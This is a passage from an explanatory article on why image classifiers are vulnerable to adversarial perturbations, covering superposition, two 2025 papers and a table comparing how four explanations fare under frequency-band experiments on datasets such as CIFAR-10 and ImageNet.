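Two studies from 2025 propose a more specific mechanism called superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has internal dimensions. The features then can't all be at right angles, so changing one affects others. For example, if three features lie in a plane at 120 degrees to one another, adding one unit of the second and one unit of the third has the same effect as removing one unit of the first. An attacker could therefore hide a cat's ears from the network by adding traces of two features unrelated to cats.

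*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) shows that superposition is enough to make networks vulnerable in artificial tasks where it can be precisely controlled. Networks trained on similar data also developed similar interference. This would explain why attacks transfer between networks, even if the attacks don't alter features of the target class. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) reports three experiments on toy models and a ResNet-18, and concludes that superposition is at least one cause of vulnerability.

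The second of these papers also suggests that perturbations look like high-frequency noise because an attack changes many unrelated features at once, and the sum of these changes has no visible structure. If so, the fine grain of a perturbation would be weak evidence of which frequencies the network normally relies on. This explanation doesn't easily account for why the spectrum of attacks differs between datasets, unless the frequencies of the interfering features differ too.

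### What each explanation predicts

The explanations predict different results in three tests. A researcher can remove a frequency band from the training images, add a filter or penalty that makes a network ignore the band, or confine an attack to the band. In the table, the band removed or ignored is the high frequencies.

| Explanation | Removed from training images | Network made to ignore them | Attack confined to one band |
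|---|---|---|---|
| High-frequency reliance is the main cause | Most attacks fail | Most attacks fail | High-frequency attacks work; low-frequency ones mostly fail |
| Non-robust features | Attacks move to fragile features in other bands | Robustness rises only if most fragile features were in the band | Works in any band where the network uses fragile features |
| Label information sets the margins | Margins grow at high frequencies, with no general gain elsewhere | Same as removal | Needs the smallest perturbation where the training images carry usable label information |
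| Geometry of representations | Little change unless classes become better separated | Little change unless classes become better separated | Depends on which waves the network magnifies, so no band is special in advance |
| Results so far | 0.05% accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10, against 51.7% after adversarial training | A low-frequency penalty gave 41% on SVHN but 0% on CIFAR-10 and Small ImageNet | High frequencies worked best on CIFAR-10, low and middle ones on ImageNet |

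The results contradict the first explanation but don't distinguish between the others, which are partly compatible. Label information could determine which frequencies a network uses, some of the resulting features could be fragile, and the network's geometry could determine how much a small change to them affects its output. The geometric account is the hardest to test this way, because it can't be used to predict anything about a frequency band until someone measures how much the network amplifies changes in that band.

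Nakkiran's black and white squares do distinguish between the explanations. Only a square's average brightness carries information about its label, and a small perturbation can't reverse that. So neither the explanation based on non-robust features nor the one based on the position of the label information predicts that the network will be fragile. The geometric explanation is consistent with the result, because to fit the wrong labels the network had to magnify tiny differences between almost identical images and give them different answers.
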